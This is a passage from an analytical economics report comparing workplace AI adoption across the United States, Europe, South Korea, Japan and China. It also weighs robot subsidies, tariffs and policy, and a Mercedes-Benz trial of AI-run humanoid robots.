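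The American lead is less certain when all uses of AI are counted. Five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. Bick and colleagues applied that ratio to the American production figure and projected that 34% of American firms use AI for some purpose. But when the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025, only 17% of firms said yes, less than the 20% that Eurostat had found in the EU months earlier.

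The study argues that the bureau's single general question misses firms that a list of specific technologies would catch, and an earlier Census supplement with such a list produced higher rates. But the projection assumes that American firms split their AI use between production and other work the way European firms do, and the 17% figure gives some reason to doubt that. The study also cites a survey of senior executives in which 78% of American firms and 65% of German firms used AI. That survey overrepresents large firms, at least in its American sample, so its rates are probably too high. The American lead among firms is likely, but much less certain than the lead among workers.

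AI use differs more within Europe than between Europe and the United States. More than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used AI in 2025, compared with 26% in Germany and less than 10% in Poland and Romania. The EU average rose from 8% in 2021 to 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, and the countries that started ahead gained the most. In 2025 Eurostat added software that generates pictures, video and sound to its list of AI technologies, which could explain a little of the latest increase.

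### Occupations, industries and firm size

The same groups use AI most in all seven countries. Use is on average 25 percentage points higher among university graduates than among other workers, and 14 points higher among workers up to age 45 than among older ones. In every country, more than half of workers in computing and mathematical occupations use AI, compared with fewer than 27% in personal services. Use is also higher at larger workplaces. In the United States, 53% of workers at sites with more than 250 employees use AI, compared with 26% at sites with fewer than ten.

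A country with more graduates, more software firms and larger workplaces should therefore have more AI users, even if similar workers use AI at the same rate everywhere. Bick and colleagues measured the effect of such differences with a decomposition like the one that separates industry mix from intensity in robot use. The average gap in AI use between the United States and the six European countries was 10.9 percentage points. Differences in workers, jobs and firms accounted for 6.1 points of it, or 55%. Two-thirds of those 6.1 points came from occupation, industry and firm size, and one-third from age, education and sex.

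If Sweden had the American mix of workers and firms, it would use AI about as much as the United States does, closing its current gap. With the same mix, Britain would use less AI than it does now.

The 55% depends on applying American patterns of use to the European mix, and in America use differs unusually sharply between large and small workplaces. Size makes less difference in Germany, France and Italy, so a calculation using their patterns would probably attribute less of the gap to firm size. Finer occupational categories would have the opposite effect, because a broad group such as "managers" can contain quite different jobs in two countries.

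### Employers that encourage AI use

Earlier research found that American companies got more out of information technology than European ones in the 1990s and 2000s, including at their sites in Europe, and that management practices accounted for most of the difference. Bick and colleagues cite this research and look for a similar pattern in AI.

AI use is linked to management quality, both across countries and among firms within a country. Among eight European countries, those with better management scores in an international survey of manufacturers have more firms using AI, with a correlation of 0.81, but the sample is small and the scores date from 2013 and 2014. Evidence from Britain is more convincing. In an official survey from late 2023, 20% of the best-managed tenth of firms used AI, compared with 2% of the worst-managed tenth. The relationship held after adjusting for firms' size,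 age, industry and region.

In their own survey, the researchers asked workers whether their employer rewards individual performance, promotes people for performance instead of length of service, and acts when someone consistently does poor work. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher on an index combining these answers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI.

The index stops predicting AI use once the researchers account for whether the employer encourages it and provides the tools. Among workers whose employer offered no encouragement, tools or training, 10% used AI. The rate was 47% with encouragement alone and 21% with tools alone. Training made no difference once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools.

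In the United States, 42% of employees said their employers both encouraged them to use AI and gave them tools for it, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. About 70% of French and Italian employees received no encouragement, tools or training.

When the researchers added encouragement to the decomposition, the explained share of the gap rose above 95% in five of the six European countries and to 67% in Britain. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. The 55% and the 80% overlap, so they can't be added together. With encouragement included, the mix of workers and firms accounted for at most a fifth of the gap, presumably because large firms and computer-heavy industries also encourage AI most.

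*Mind the gap* (2026), a summary from Brookings, the American think tank that published the study, says that management practices drove most of the gap. The study itself calls its evidence correlational, and that caution is justified. A worker who uses AI every day is more likely to remember an email from the boss recommending it. Employers also have more reason to promote AI where staff already find it useful, so encouragement could be partly a result of use. The researchers asked about encouragement and use at the same time, so they can't tell which came first.

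American workers use AI more than European workers, by 18% to 68% at work and by 11% to 41% outside work, depending on the country. Employers have little say over what people do at home, so something else, perhaps a general readiness to try new software, seems to explain part of the American lead. The comparison is only a rough check on the employer's role, though, because some private use may start at the office.

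### Time saved and productivity

AI users in the study estimated how many more hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without AI. Their estimated savings averaged 5.8% of their working time, or about 0.6 hours for each hour they spent using AI. If non-users are counted as saving nothing, the savings come to 2.3% of all working hours in the United States and 1.4% across the six European countries, ranging from 1% in France to 1.8% in Britain. Most of the difference came from how many workers used AI. Savings per user varied less, at 6.1% of working time in the United States and 4.8% in the lowest country.

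People may misjudge how much time AI saves them. The researchers counted any answer under an hour as zero to keep their estimates low, and they judge the results broadly in line with experiments. Eight experimental and similar studies found productivity gains of 5% to 96%, averaging 31%, though researchers may have tended to choose tasks that suit AI.

The study also compares AI use with official productivity statistics for industries in 29 European countries, allowing for each country's and each industry's general trend. From 2022 to 2024, a ten-percentage-point higher share of firms using AI was associated with 2.2 to 5.2 percentage points more total growth in an industry's output per worker. From 2019 to 2024 the figure was 2.4 to 5 points, but the relationship was not statistically significant without utilities, whose output is volatile. The study found no relationship between 2015 and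 2019, before generative AI, as would be expected if AI were responsible for the later one.

American industries show a similar pattern. Industries where the share of workers using AI was ten percentage points higher had about 3.7 points of extra productivity growth between 2019 and 2025, relative to their earlier trends. At that rate, America's 11-point lead over Europe in AI use would correspond to about 4.1 points of extra productivity growth.

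AI is unlikely to have caused growth on that scale. If AI raised the productivity of only the workers who use it, each additional user would have to become 37% more productive for a ten-point higher share of users to add 3.7 points of growth, but users report saving about 6% of their time. Those savings imply an American advantage over European countries of 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on the country. Industries such as software may have grown quickly for other reasons and also adopted AI early. Bick and colleagues do not present the relationship as causal.

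Employers may not benefit from the time AI saves their workers. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a study from South Korea's central bank, asked workers how much time AI saved them and how much more they produced. Users saved 3.8% of their working time on average, but the correlation between time saved and extra output was 0.008, effectively zero. Many workers used the time saved to have a lighter day. According to Kim, in *Bank of Korea report*, output did rise among the self-employed, professionals and heavy users, whom the central bank describes as having stronger incentives and more freedom. Besides deciding whether staff use AI, management may therefore determine whether the firm gains from it.

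### Microsoft's estimates and the case of France

Microsoft ranks countries in a quite different order. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given quarter. According to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the company starts with anonymized data from its own products and adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. 조 (2026), in *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승*, reports second-quarter figures for France and South Korea, and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports those for the United States and Japan.

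| Country | Second half of 2025 (Microsoft) | First quarter of 2026 (Microsoft) | Second quarter of 2026 (Microsoft) | Workers using AI for their job, early 2026 (Bick and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% | among the three lowest of seven countries |
| United Kingdom | 38.9% | 42.2% | no figure | 36% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% | not in the survey |
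| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% | 43% |
| Germany | 28.6% | 31.1% | no figure | among the three lowest of seven countries |
| Italy | 27.8% | 30.2% | no figure | 26% |
| Japan | about 19% | 22.5% | 24.7% | not in the survey |

France ranks fourth in the world for AI use by Microsoft's estimate but near the bottom of the seven-country survey. One difference is that Microsoft counts students, retired people under 65 and anyone who uses a chatbot at home, while Bick and colleagues count only use for a job, so France could have many private users and few at work. The low figure for work is fairly solid, because Eurostat's 2025 household survey, which covered use in the past three months, found a rate among French workers within four points of it.

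But private use can't fully explain France's lead of about 17 points in Microsoft's figures. Bick and colleagues found that American workers use AI more than French workers both on the job and outside it, so the lead would have to come from people without jobs. If they make up 30% of the working-age population in both countries, their rate of AI use would need to be more than 55 points higher in France than in the United States, which is hard to believe.

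Much of the discrepancy therefore probably comes from measurement. Microsoft sees only part of what people do on phones and on computers made by other companies, and has to estimate the rest. If Americans do more of their chatting with AI on devices that Microsoft can't observe, and the adjustment is too small, the American figure will be too low. It does look low, since Microsoft puts use for any purpose at 33% of working-age Americans, while more than half of employed Americans told Bick and colleagues that they use AI outside work. Microsoft's figures are more useful for following one country over time than for ranking countries by use at work.

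### South Korea's rapid rise

By Microsoft's measure, South Korea's AI adoption rate rose from about 26% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Nam (2026) reports in *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* that the country had the largest increase of any major economy for three consecutive quarters through the second quarter of 2026.

Surveys suggest that Korean workers used AI heavily even before that rise. Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 workers aged 15 to 64 in May and June 2025 and found that 51.8% had used generative AI for work at some time and 37.4% had used it in the previous week. The weekly figure is almost the same as the 37.1% that Bick and colleagues found for American workers, on average across their 2025 and 2026 surveys. HRM Asia's *Over half of South Korea's workforce now uses GenAI* describes the 51.8% figure as roughly twice the American rate, but the weekly figures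 are a better match because the article compares Koreans who had ever used AI for work by mid-2025 with an American estimate of 26.5% from late 2024.

South Korean workers use AI as much as American workers do, even though a smaller share of them hold the professional and office jobs where Suh and Oh found that Koreans use AI most. Age matters even more in South Korea than in the other countries. Workers in their twenties were 32 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar workers in their fifties.

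Microsoft attributes part of the rise to language. Early chatbots were much weaker in Korean than in English, and Korean use of ChatGPT surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which handled Korean far better, in August 2025. This timing fits the faster growth in late 2025, but Koreans were adopting AI quickly before then. An official panel survey reported by Son found that the share of South Koreans who had ever used generative AI rose from 12.3% in 2023 to 24.0% in 2024 and 38.9% in 2025. Suh and Oh's figure of 51.8% for workers also predates GPT-5. Better Korean can account for some of the latest growth, but not for the already high level of use before it.

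Kim reports that only 9.6% of Korean firms had adopted AI in 2024, which suggests that many workers began using it without waiting for their employers. Use was still more common in large companies, where 66.5% of workers used generative AI, compared with 52.7% in smaller ones, according to a Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry survey of 3,000 workers reported in *Large-SME Gap Widens in AI Adoption* (Jeong, 2026).

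Estimates of the benefits vary even more than estimates of use. In *Generative AI cuts work hours by 17% on average* (2026), a news report on a poll by the same chamber, workers said AI saved them 8.4 hours a week. Suh and Oh's figure is equivalent to about 1.5 hours. They asked about each task separately to limit memory errors, and their estimate is also closer to what Bick and colleagues found in Europe and America.

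### Japan's low rate

Generative AI use in Japan roughly doubled in a year but remained lower than in the United States, Germany and China, the other countries surveyed. In early 2026, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked people whether they had ever used a generative AI service at work or in daily life. In Japan 58.8% had, up from 26.7% a year earlier (*個人におけるAI利用*). The new survey included people aged 15 to 19 for the first time. Without them the figure was 52.2%, still nearly double the previous year's, according to *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026).

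The ministry surveyed the same number of people in each age group. Since one-sixth of them were teenagers, the two averages imply that about 92% of Japanese aged 15 to 19 had used generative AI. The gap with the other countries is widest among people over 30. Japan's low overall rate is therefore mostly due to low use among adults, who make up most of its workforce. Japanese users also rely more on text services than users in the other three countries, and far fewer of them have tried AI for images, music or computer code.

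The mix of occupations explains part of the gap in AI use between Japan and the United States. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks are 42% of Japanese workers and about 60% of American ones. If 55% of people in those occupations and 20% of other workers used AI, which is roughly the American pattern, the rate would be 41% in the United States and about 35% in Japan, or 85% of the American rate. Microsoft's estimate for Japan is 75% of its estimate for the United States, so occupation could account for more than half of the shortfall, although Microsoft's figures also include private use and people without jobs.

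Language was a serious obstacle to AI use in Japan at first. Microsoft reports that older models correctly answered about 51% of questions on Japanese professional exams, while recent ones answer more than 90%. On one difficult general-knowledge test, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Yet Microsoft still put AI use in Japan at 24.7% by mid-2026. Even if language was the main barrier at first, it should matter much less now, though people who found early chatbots useless may be slow to try again.

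Japanese management may also hold back AI use. Large Japanese companies have traditionally promoted people by seniority, and Bick and colleagues found less AI use where promotion depends on length of service. They did not survey Japan, so applying their finding there is a guess. The ministry's survey of companies, *企業等におけるAI利用の進展*, is consistent with this guess but does not test it. In Japan, 68.9% of respondents said their company had a policy of using generative AI, either actively or in limited areas. That was up from 49.7% a year earlier but still lower than in the United States, Germany or China.

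MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026) reports from the same white paper that 86.4% of Japanese companies used generative AI in 2025. That figure looks much too high because the survey left out the least digital companies. According to the white paper's appendix, the respondents were managers at firms with at least ten employees that had already begun digitalization projects, so the figure isn't comparable with Eurostat's 20%.

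### China

The ministry's surveys also cover China. APP's *Japan lagging in generative AI use with 26.7% adoption in FY 2024* (2025) gives 81.2% for China and 68.8% for the United States in the previous year's survey. Microsoft's estimates suggest much lower use in China, which was not among the 25 leading countries in the first quarter of 2026, so its rate must have been no more than Italy's 30.2%.

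Both sources are weak for China. The Japanese ministry's latest survey reached only 624 people there, all from an online panel whose members are likely to be more urban and have younger habits than the average Chinese adult. Such a panel will reach few of the many Chinese people who work on farms, on building sites and in small workshops. Microsoft infers Chinese use from its own products, but many people in China use domestic chatbots on their phones. The true share of Chinese people who use AI probably lies well between the two figures. Neither figure measures how many people use AI for work, and neither can show whether China is ahead of the United States.

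### Labor cost, job mix or management

Labor cost explains the least about who uses AI at work. German factory workers cost more than American ones, yet German workers use AI much less. South Korean labor costs a little over half as much as American labor, yet Korean workers use AI about as often as Americans. Across Europe, firms in richer, higher-wage countries use more AI, but those countries also have more professionals and larger firms. A $20 subscription pays for itself at any European wage, so although high wages may give firms more reason to save time, they seldom determine whether the software is worth buying.

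Industrial structure and management are closer in importance between the United States and Europe. In the first decomposition, differences in occupation, industry and firm size account for about 37% of the gap, and differences in age, education and sex for about 18%. Management could explain up to the remaining 45%, not counting any effect it has on the mix of jobs and firms. It would outweigh industrial structure only if it explained more than four-fifths of that remainder, and the higher American use of AI at home suggests that some of the remainder has another source.

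Industrial structure is therefore a slightly better supported explanation than management. A country's occupations and firm sizes were in place long before ChatGPT, so AI use can't have caused them, while encouragement may partly result from use. But large firms may use more AI because they are better managed, in which case some of the 37% should be attributed to management. The earlier research on computers suggests a better test, comparing American-owned and locally owned offices in the same European city. If the American-owned offices used much more AI for the same kind of work, the case for management would be far stronger.

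## Government programs and the supply of cheap robots

Governments can cut tens of thousands of dollars from the cost of a robot system but can do little to make a $20 AI subscription more attractive. Most of the policies economists have studied therefore concern robots, and the largest programs are in China.

### How policy changes the buyer's decision

A subsidy lowers the labor cost at which automation starts to save money. Subsidies in Chinese city schemes average 17.5%, which lowers that threshold from about $4.70 an hour to about $3.90 for the $250,000 system running two shifts. Chinese factory labor probably costs more than $4.70 an hour, so the subsidy makes the purchase more profitable but doesn't change the decision to buy.

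The subsidy changes the decision only for tasks near the threshold. If labor costs $7 an hour, those are the tasks where a machine would otherwise break even at a labor cost between $7 and about $8.50 an hour.

Faster tax write-offs mostly let a firm save the same tax sooner. An American company that buys the same system will eventually deduct the full $250,000 from its taxable profit, which saves $52,500 at the federal rate of 21%. Deducting it all in the first year instead of in five equal yearly parts is worth about $5,300 more at 6% interest, or 2% of the price.

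A national target can make buying robots less risky, although it doesn't directly affect their price. If managers expect many more robots in their region, they can also expect more installers, trained technicians and spare parts. Chinese local officials have career reasons to carry out national plans, so a firm that automates can expect their help.

A domestic supplier can lower both the price and the cost of service. *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?* (Ma, 2024) puts the average price of an industrial robot in China at $40,000. If a full system costs three times as much, or $120,000, it would pay for itself in about 29 months at $7 an hour, compared with 60 months for the $250,000 system. The average subsidy would shorten the 29 months to 24. The comparison is loose because the higher price comes from an American supplier's calculator, but it suggests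 that a cheap system matters more to a Chinese buyer than a subsidy does.

### China's plans since 2015

In 2015 the Chinese government launched Made in China 2025, a strategy for moving its factories into more advanced production. It followed with a robotics plan for 2016 to 2020 that aimed to expand robot use tenfold by 2025, according to ITIF. China had about 256,000 industrial robots at the end of 2015, and its robot density in 2025 implies about 2.36 million, roughly nine times as many.

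The Chinese government was less successful with its goal for the country's robot makers. It wanted Chinese-made robots to take more than half of the world market by 2020, according to Cheng, Drozd and colleagues (2021) in *The Future of Labor*. That year Chinese makers had only 30% of their home market.

A second robotics plan, published in 2021, called for 500 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers by 2025. China passed that level in 2024, with 567, on the old count of Chinese workers, but reached only 193 in 2025 on the corrected count. China still beat the target in terms of growth, because the target was about twice the density the IFR had published for 2020, and China's corrected density rose by 147% over the five years.

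Local governments provided most of the help for buyers, and some called their programs "machine substitution", meaning the replacement of workers with machines. Ma searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations and found 244 city-level subsidy policies for robot buyers between 2014 and 2023. The number of cities with such policies rose from two in 2014 to 93 by 2023, about a third of the total. Most policies paid between 5% and 30% of the cost, and about 85% did not restrict a firm's size or qualifications.

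Many cities also used the subsidies to support local manufacturers. About 43% of the policies subsidized only locally made robots, and another 28% gave larger subsidies for them, so a firm that wanted a Japanese robot might get less money or none.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, shifts the emphasis from traditional automation to robots that use AI, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Thousands of regional and industry plans must follow the national plan's aims. The IFR expects wide use of AI in conventional industrial robots to take another five to ten years.

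Data from working robots is valuable for training AI, and Chinese regulators have begun to protect it. In November 2026 they blocked the Japanese investor SoftBank from buying the Swiss company ABB's robot business for $5.4 billion. Wessling (2026), in *Chinese regulators block SoftBank's $5.4B acquisition of ABB Robotics*, reports that the regulators feared the data would go overseas and help train AI models.

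### The rise of Chinese robot makers

Chinese robot makers' share of their home market rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, according to the IFR. Their 2024 share was 85% in the metal and machinery industry and 59% in electronics. These figures imply an average of about 46% in all other industries, including cars.

Chinese makers' share of robot installations in China then fell slightly, to 55% in 2025. Xinhua reports that they installed 195,000 robots that year, 15% more than in 2024, while foreign suppliers' installations grew by 27%. The share may have fallen because carmakers, which buy more foreign brands, sharply increased their orders. If Chinese makers kept their 85% share in metal and machinery, that industry accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in their installations.

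There is much less evidence on prices. Cheng and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of industrial robots, adjusted for quality, fell by four-fifths between 1990 and 2004, while wages in the six countries studied roughly doubled. Most of China's robot boom came later, when robots were already far cheaper than in 1990.

More recent price evidence is anecdotal. ITIF's *A Time to Act*, a report on American robot policy, quotes two advisers to manufacturers in Michigan who said that costs in some areas, such as robotics and smart sensors, had fallen by as much as 80% in three years. Equipment that once cost about $750,000 might now cost close to $100,000. These may be a few favorable cases, and cheaper Chinese competition is only one possible cause of the declines.

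### Billions or hundreds of billions

Estimates of Chinese robot subsidies vary by a factor of more than twenty. ITIF reports that Guangdong province planned in 2018 to invest 943 billion yuan (about $135 billion) in replacing workers with machines, and that Anhui province announced 600 billion yuan (about $86 billion) for industrial upgrading, including robots. Boston Consulting Group put the subsidies at around $6 billion.

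ITIF calls the accuracy of the provincial figures "perhaps dubious" and suspects that some firms committed fraud to collect subsidies, though it thinks most of the reported robots are real. Its later report mistakenly describes Guangdong's planned spending as money the province had invested.

The Guangdong figure cannot be a robot subsidy. Factories across China installed about 154,000 robots in 2018. At $40,000 per robot, or $120,000 for a full system, the systems cost about $18.5 billion in total. Guangdong's plan was seven times that amount, and probably included companies' own spending on all kinds of equipment.

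The smaller figure is more plausible. China installed about 1.34 million robots from 2015 to 2022. If every buyer had received a subsidy of 17.5% on a $40,000 robot, the total would have been about $9.4 billion, or $28 billion if the subsidy had applied to full systems. Most cities had no subsidy scheme in those years, so actual payments to buyers were probably well below these totals. The totals also exclude support for robot makers, which could be large.

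A Chinese state venture capital fund hopes to raise $138 billion by 2045 for several technologies. ITIF describes the full amount as money China is investing in AI and robot manufacturing, and also contrasts it with the $30 million budget of an American robotics institute. Among smaller local programs, Beijing has announced a $1.4 billion robotics fund and Shenzhen a $630 million package for AI and robots.

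### Did the subsidies raise adoption?

No study has directly measured how many more robots Chinese factories bought because of subsidies. Ma had no robot counts by city, so the study looked at patents and new companies instead. It compares cities that introduced subsidies with a weighted mix of other cities that had followed similar trends beforehand. After a city introduced a subsidy, applications for robotics patents rose by 13.6% and the number of robot-making firms rose by 29.5%.

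Among other manufacturers, large industrial firms in the subsidized cities increased revenue by 7.8% and employment by 5.8%, but the number of new manufacturing firms fell by about 14%. Ma argues that large firms gain more from the same subsidy because they can borrow more cheaply, and so they take customers from smaller rivals.

The cities with subsidies were richer than the rest, had many more large manufacturers, and averaged about 480 robotics patents, compared with 67 elsewhere. The method adjusts for these differences only if the cities would have followed similar trends without the subsidies. Su (2025), who discussed a later version of the study at a finance conference, called it well executed, but his first criticism was of this part of the method. A robot maker might also register in a subsidized city to qualify for its preference for local firms, which would raise that city's count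 without adding to China's total.

Ma then used an economic model to estimate the effect on purchases. A 20% subsidy raised demand for robots by 65% and total output by 1.2%, but lowered productivity by 2.4%, because it widened the gap between automated and less automated firms. The subsidy improved overall welfare slightly at rates up to 10% and reduced it above 20%. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that every firm can claim the subsidy.

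In practice, few firms received subsidies for robots. In a survey of 1,618 Chinese manufacturers covering 2015 to 2017, Cheng and colleagues found that 37 of the 171 firms that invested in robots or computer-controlled machines received a subsidy for them. The subsidies covered about 12% of the machines' cost for those 37 firms, and less than 4% when averaged across all 171. Some cities paid only for Chinese-made robots, and others ran out of money. In another survey of Chinese manufacturers, 15% of the firms using robots had received robot subsidies, according to an LSE blog post by its researchers. Firms with larger wage bills or more workers quitting were also more likely to use robots.

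Cheng and colleagues also estimated how strongly firms replace workers with machines when machines become cheaper. Among firms that were already automating, a 1% fall in the price of machines led to about 3.8% more automation equipment per production worker. At that rate, an average subsidy of 3.6% would add about 15%. The estimate leaves out firms that automated for the first time because of a subsidy and any fall in prices due to new Chinese robot makers. Many cities also introduced subsidy schemes after 2017.

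Some of the money was wasted. China Economic Review's *Chinese robotics firms fatten on subsidies*, drawing on the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes local governments putting hundreds of millions of yuan into the industry in half a year. Profits at some robot companies rose by as much as 60%. The article attributes the abuse to badly designed incentives and compares the waste with that in earlier programs for electric vehicles and renewable energy.

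### China's targets for AI use

China also has a program called "AI Plus" for spreading AI software. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets of more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications.

These percentages are hard to compare with the 43% of American workers who use generative AI in their jobs. A phone with a built-in assistant might count toward the Chinese target even if its owner never uses AI for work. By a loose enough measure, China had already passed the 2027 target when the government set it, since 81% of Chinese respondents to an earlier Japanese government survey had used generative AI. Progress toward 90% will therefore be weak evidence of higher productivity unless the government also publishes data on how firms use the software.

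### South Korea, Japan and Europe

South Korea has had a law promoting robots since 2008. The government's current plan, for 2024–2028, provides $2.2 billion for manufacturing and service robots and aims to deploy a million by 2030, according to ITIF. Korean factories install about 30,000 industrial robots a year, so most of the million would have to be service robots. Firms that invest in automation can claim an extra tax deduction of up to 7%, depending on their size.

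Japan's New Robot Strategy, which ran from 2016 to 2020, focused on areas with low productivity, such as farming, health care and infrastructure. Firms in Japan can also deduct the cost of new equipment faster than usual. Neither country's recent policies have produced a boom in robot installations.

European governments mostly fund research. The European Commission provided $183 million for a robotics program through 2025, and Germany offers research grants and a 25% tax credit for research spending. This funding may eventually lead to better robots, but it doesn't lower the price small manufacturers pay for the robots available now.

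The table applies the measures for buyers to a $250,000 system.

| Economy | Main help for a firm buying a robot | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| China | City subsidies, 17.5% on average where they exist | $44,000, but about $9,000 averaged over all automating firms (2015–2017) |
| South Korea | Extra tax deduction of up to 7% | Up to $17,500 if it comes directly off the tax bill |
| United States | Full deduction in the first year | About $5,300 |
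| Japan | Faster deduction over several years | Probably a few thousand dollars |
| EU | Mostly research funding | Little or nothing directly |

### The United States

Congress restored the full first-year deduction in 2025. ITIF had asked for more, including a 10% tax credit for manufacturers' investment, which would be worth $25,000 on the same system.

Tariffs could cancel the benefit. On October 28, 2026, President Trump declared in a proclamation that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. He imposed no tariffs but ordered trade talks, and tariffs or quotas could follow if the talks fail (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). The negotiating period ends on April 26, 2027 (Sun, 2026, *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*).

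The effect of a tariff on robots would depend on its rate and the countries it covered. A 15% tariff on the robot arm alone would raise the cost of a full system by about 5%, more than twice the value of the tax change. Some industrial equipment already faces a 15% tariff because of the metal in it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Updates Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026). A tariff on China alone would have little effect on conventional robots, because China supplied only $29.7 million of the $707 million of industrial robots that America imported in 2024, far less than Japan ($237 million) or Germany ($148 million). For a large plant, a tariff would lengthen the payback period only slightly, by about two weeks in the earlier example, but some small firms are closer to the threshold at which a robot is worth buying.

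The US government has gone further with humanoid and four-legged robots, banning new foreign models in July 2026, according to the Associated Press report *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here's why* (2026).

The United States still has no national robotics strategy. Robotics 24/7's *Trump administration eyes national robotics strategy in effort to compete with China* reported that an executive order was under consideration for 2026, but none has followed. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a bill in February to create a national robotics commission, and senators from both parties introduced their version of the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026) in June. ITIF's *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026) explains that the commission would have two years to write its final report, which would be the basis for a strategy. Even if Congress passed the bill early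 in 2027, that strategy could not appear before 2029 unless the commission finished early.

A private commission organized by the American think tank SCSP (2026) moved faster and released a preliminary report in October 2026. The report found that America leads in robotics innovation but is not on track to lead in AI-run robots.

### Policy, wages or size

ITIF attributes China's lead in robot adoption to government policy rather than market forces. The IFR's president and Jeff Burnstein of the Association for Advancing Automation also credit the national strategy. *China leading in global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Burnstein as saying that China is ahead because its strategy goes back more than a decade. He and the IFR's president both lead trade groups whose members would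 benefit from similar programs elsewhere.

The timing does not fit this explanation well. Based on the robot stocks in Ma's study, the number of robots in China grew by about 37% a year from 2010 to 2015, when hardly any city subsidized buyers, and by about 29% a year from 2015 to 2022, as subsidies spread. Growth usually slows as a stock gets larger, so subsidies may still have helped, but the boom was well under way before they spread.

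Rising wages encouraged robot adoption more than the typical subsidy did. In the threshold model, doubling the wage has the same effect as halving the price of the machine. Pay in China's larger factories more than doubled between 2014 and 2024, which is equivalent to a subsidy of over 50% for every buyer. China's shrinking workforce also encourages adoption. Zuo (2025), in *As China’s population falls, 300,000-strong robot army keeps factories humming*, cites analysts who say robots are filling gaps left by the decline.

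The size of China's manufacturing workforce explains most of its share of the world robot market. If Chinese factories bought robots at the American rate of 30 a year per 10,000 workers, they would install about 366,000, slightly more than the 354,000 they installed in 2025. The United States reached that rate without subsidies for buyers. Workforce size does not explain why Chinese factories install robots at about the American rate even though their labor is much cheaper.

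ChinaTalk's *China's Leap into Robotics for Industry* argues that China's robot use has grown faster than the economics of individual firms can explain. Its evidence is ITIF's estimate that China has 12.5 times as many robots as its wages would predict, but that estimate used the old count of Chinese workers. China's corrected wage-adjusted robot density is about 3.8 times America's. If subsidies added 15% to Chinese robot use, the density without them would be 3.3 times America's. Even if they added 65%, as in Ma's model of a universal 20% subsidy, it would still be 2.3 times America's.

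There is stronger evidence that policy changed who makes China's robots. Cities reserved subsidies for local products, and Chinese makers' home market share nearly doubled in four years. If these companies also made robots cheaper, government support for suppliers may have increased adoption more than payments to buyers did. But Chinese makers also had the world's largest market at home. Stanford King Center's *Robot Inc* reports an estimated twentyfold rise in Chinese robot production in the years after 2012, which began before most cities offered subsidies. Comparing the prices of similar Chinese and foreign robots over time would help separate the effects of policy and market size, but the published studies don't do this.

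## AI-run robots and the labor costs they meet

Designing and testing the workstation is a large part of the cost of a conventional robot, and an engineer has to redo a lot of that work when the product changes. An AI-run robot could avoid much of this expense. It could also take one person's place at an existing workbench, so a firm could compare the robot's hourly cost directly with a worker's wage.

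### Teaching a robot instead of programming it

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, so the robot can look for a part that isn't always in the same spot. A roboticist describes the usual training method in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times, engineers train a model on the recordings, and the robot can then do the task itself. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, though the roboticist had expected both tasks to require a sense of touch.

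Training robots by demonstration can lower the cost per part for small batches. A workshop that spends €40,000 on engineering to make 2,000 parts pays €20 a part, while a car plant that spreads the same cost over a million parts pays 4 cents. If the workshop instead recorded 500 three-minute demonstrations, the recording would take 25 hours, or about $1,100 of American factory labor. Engineers and computing would cost extra, but if the whole job came to €4,000, the workshop would pay €2 a part.

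The training can also carry over from one robot to another. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can adapt to a new robot in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, though it was still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

### The Mercedes-Benz test

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced DeepMind's next model on November 10, 2026. Apollo 2 humanoid robots from the American company Apptronik ran it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, a job called kitting. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model tracked the workflow. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz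 Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

Whether a 96% success rate is good enough depends on how often the robot has to act. If it handled 120 brackets an hour and failed on 4% of them, a worker would have to correct about five mistakes an hour, which at a minute each would take 8% of the worker's time. If each kit needed ten brackets and the robot handled each one correctly 96% of the time, only about two-thirds of the kits would be right the first time.

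DeepMind calls the test a proof of concept. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that the company has not published the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. Without knowing the robot's speed, outsiders can't calculate whether it cost less than a worker.

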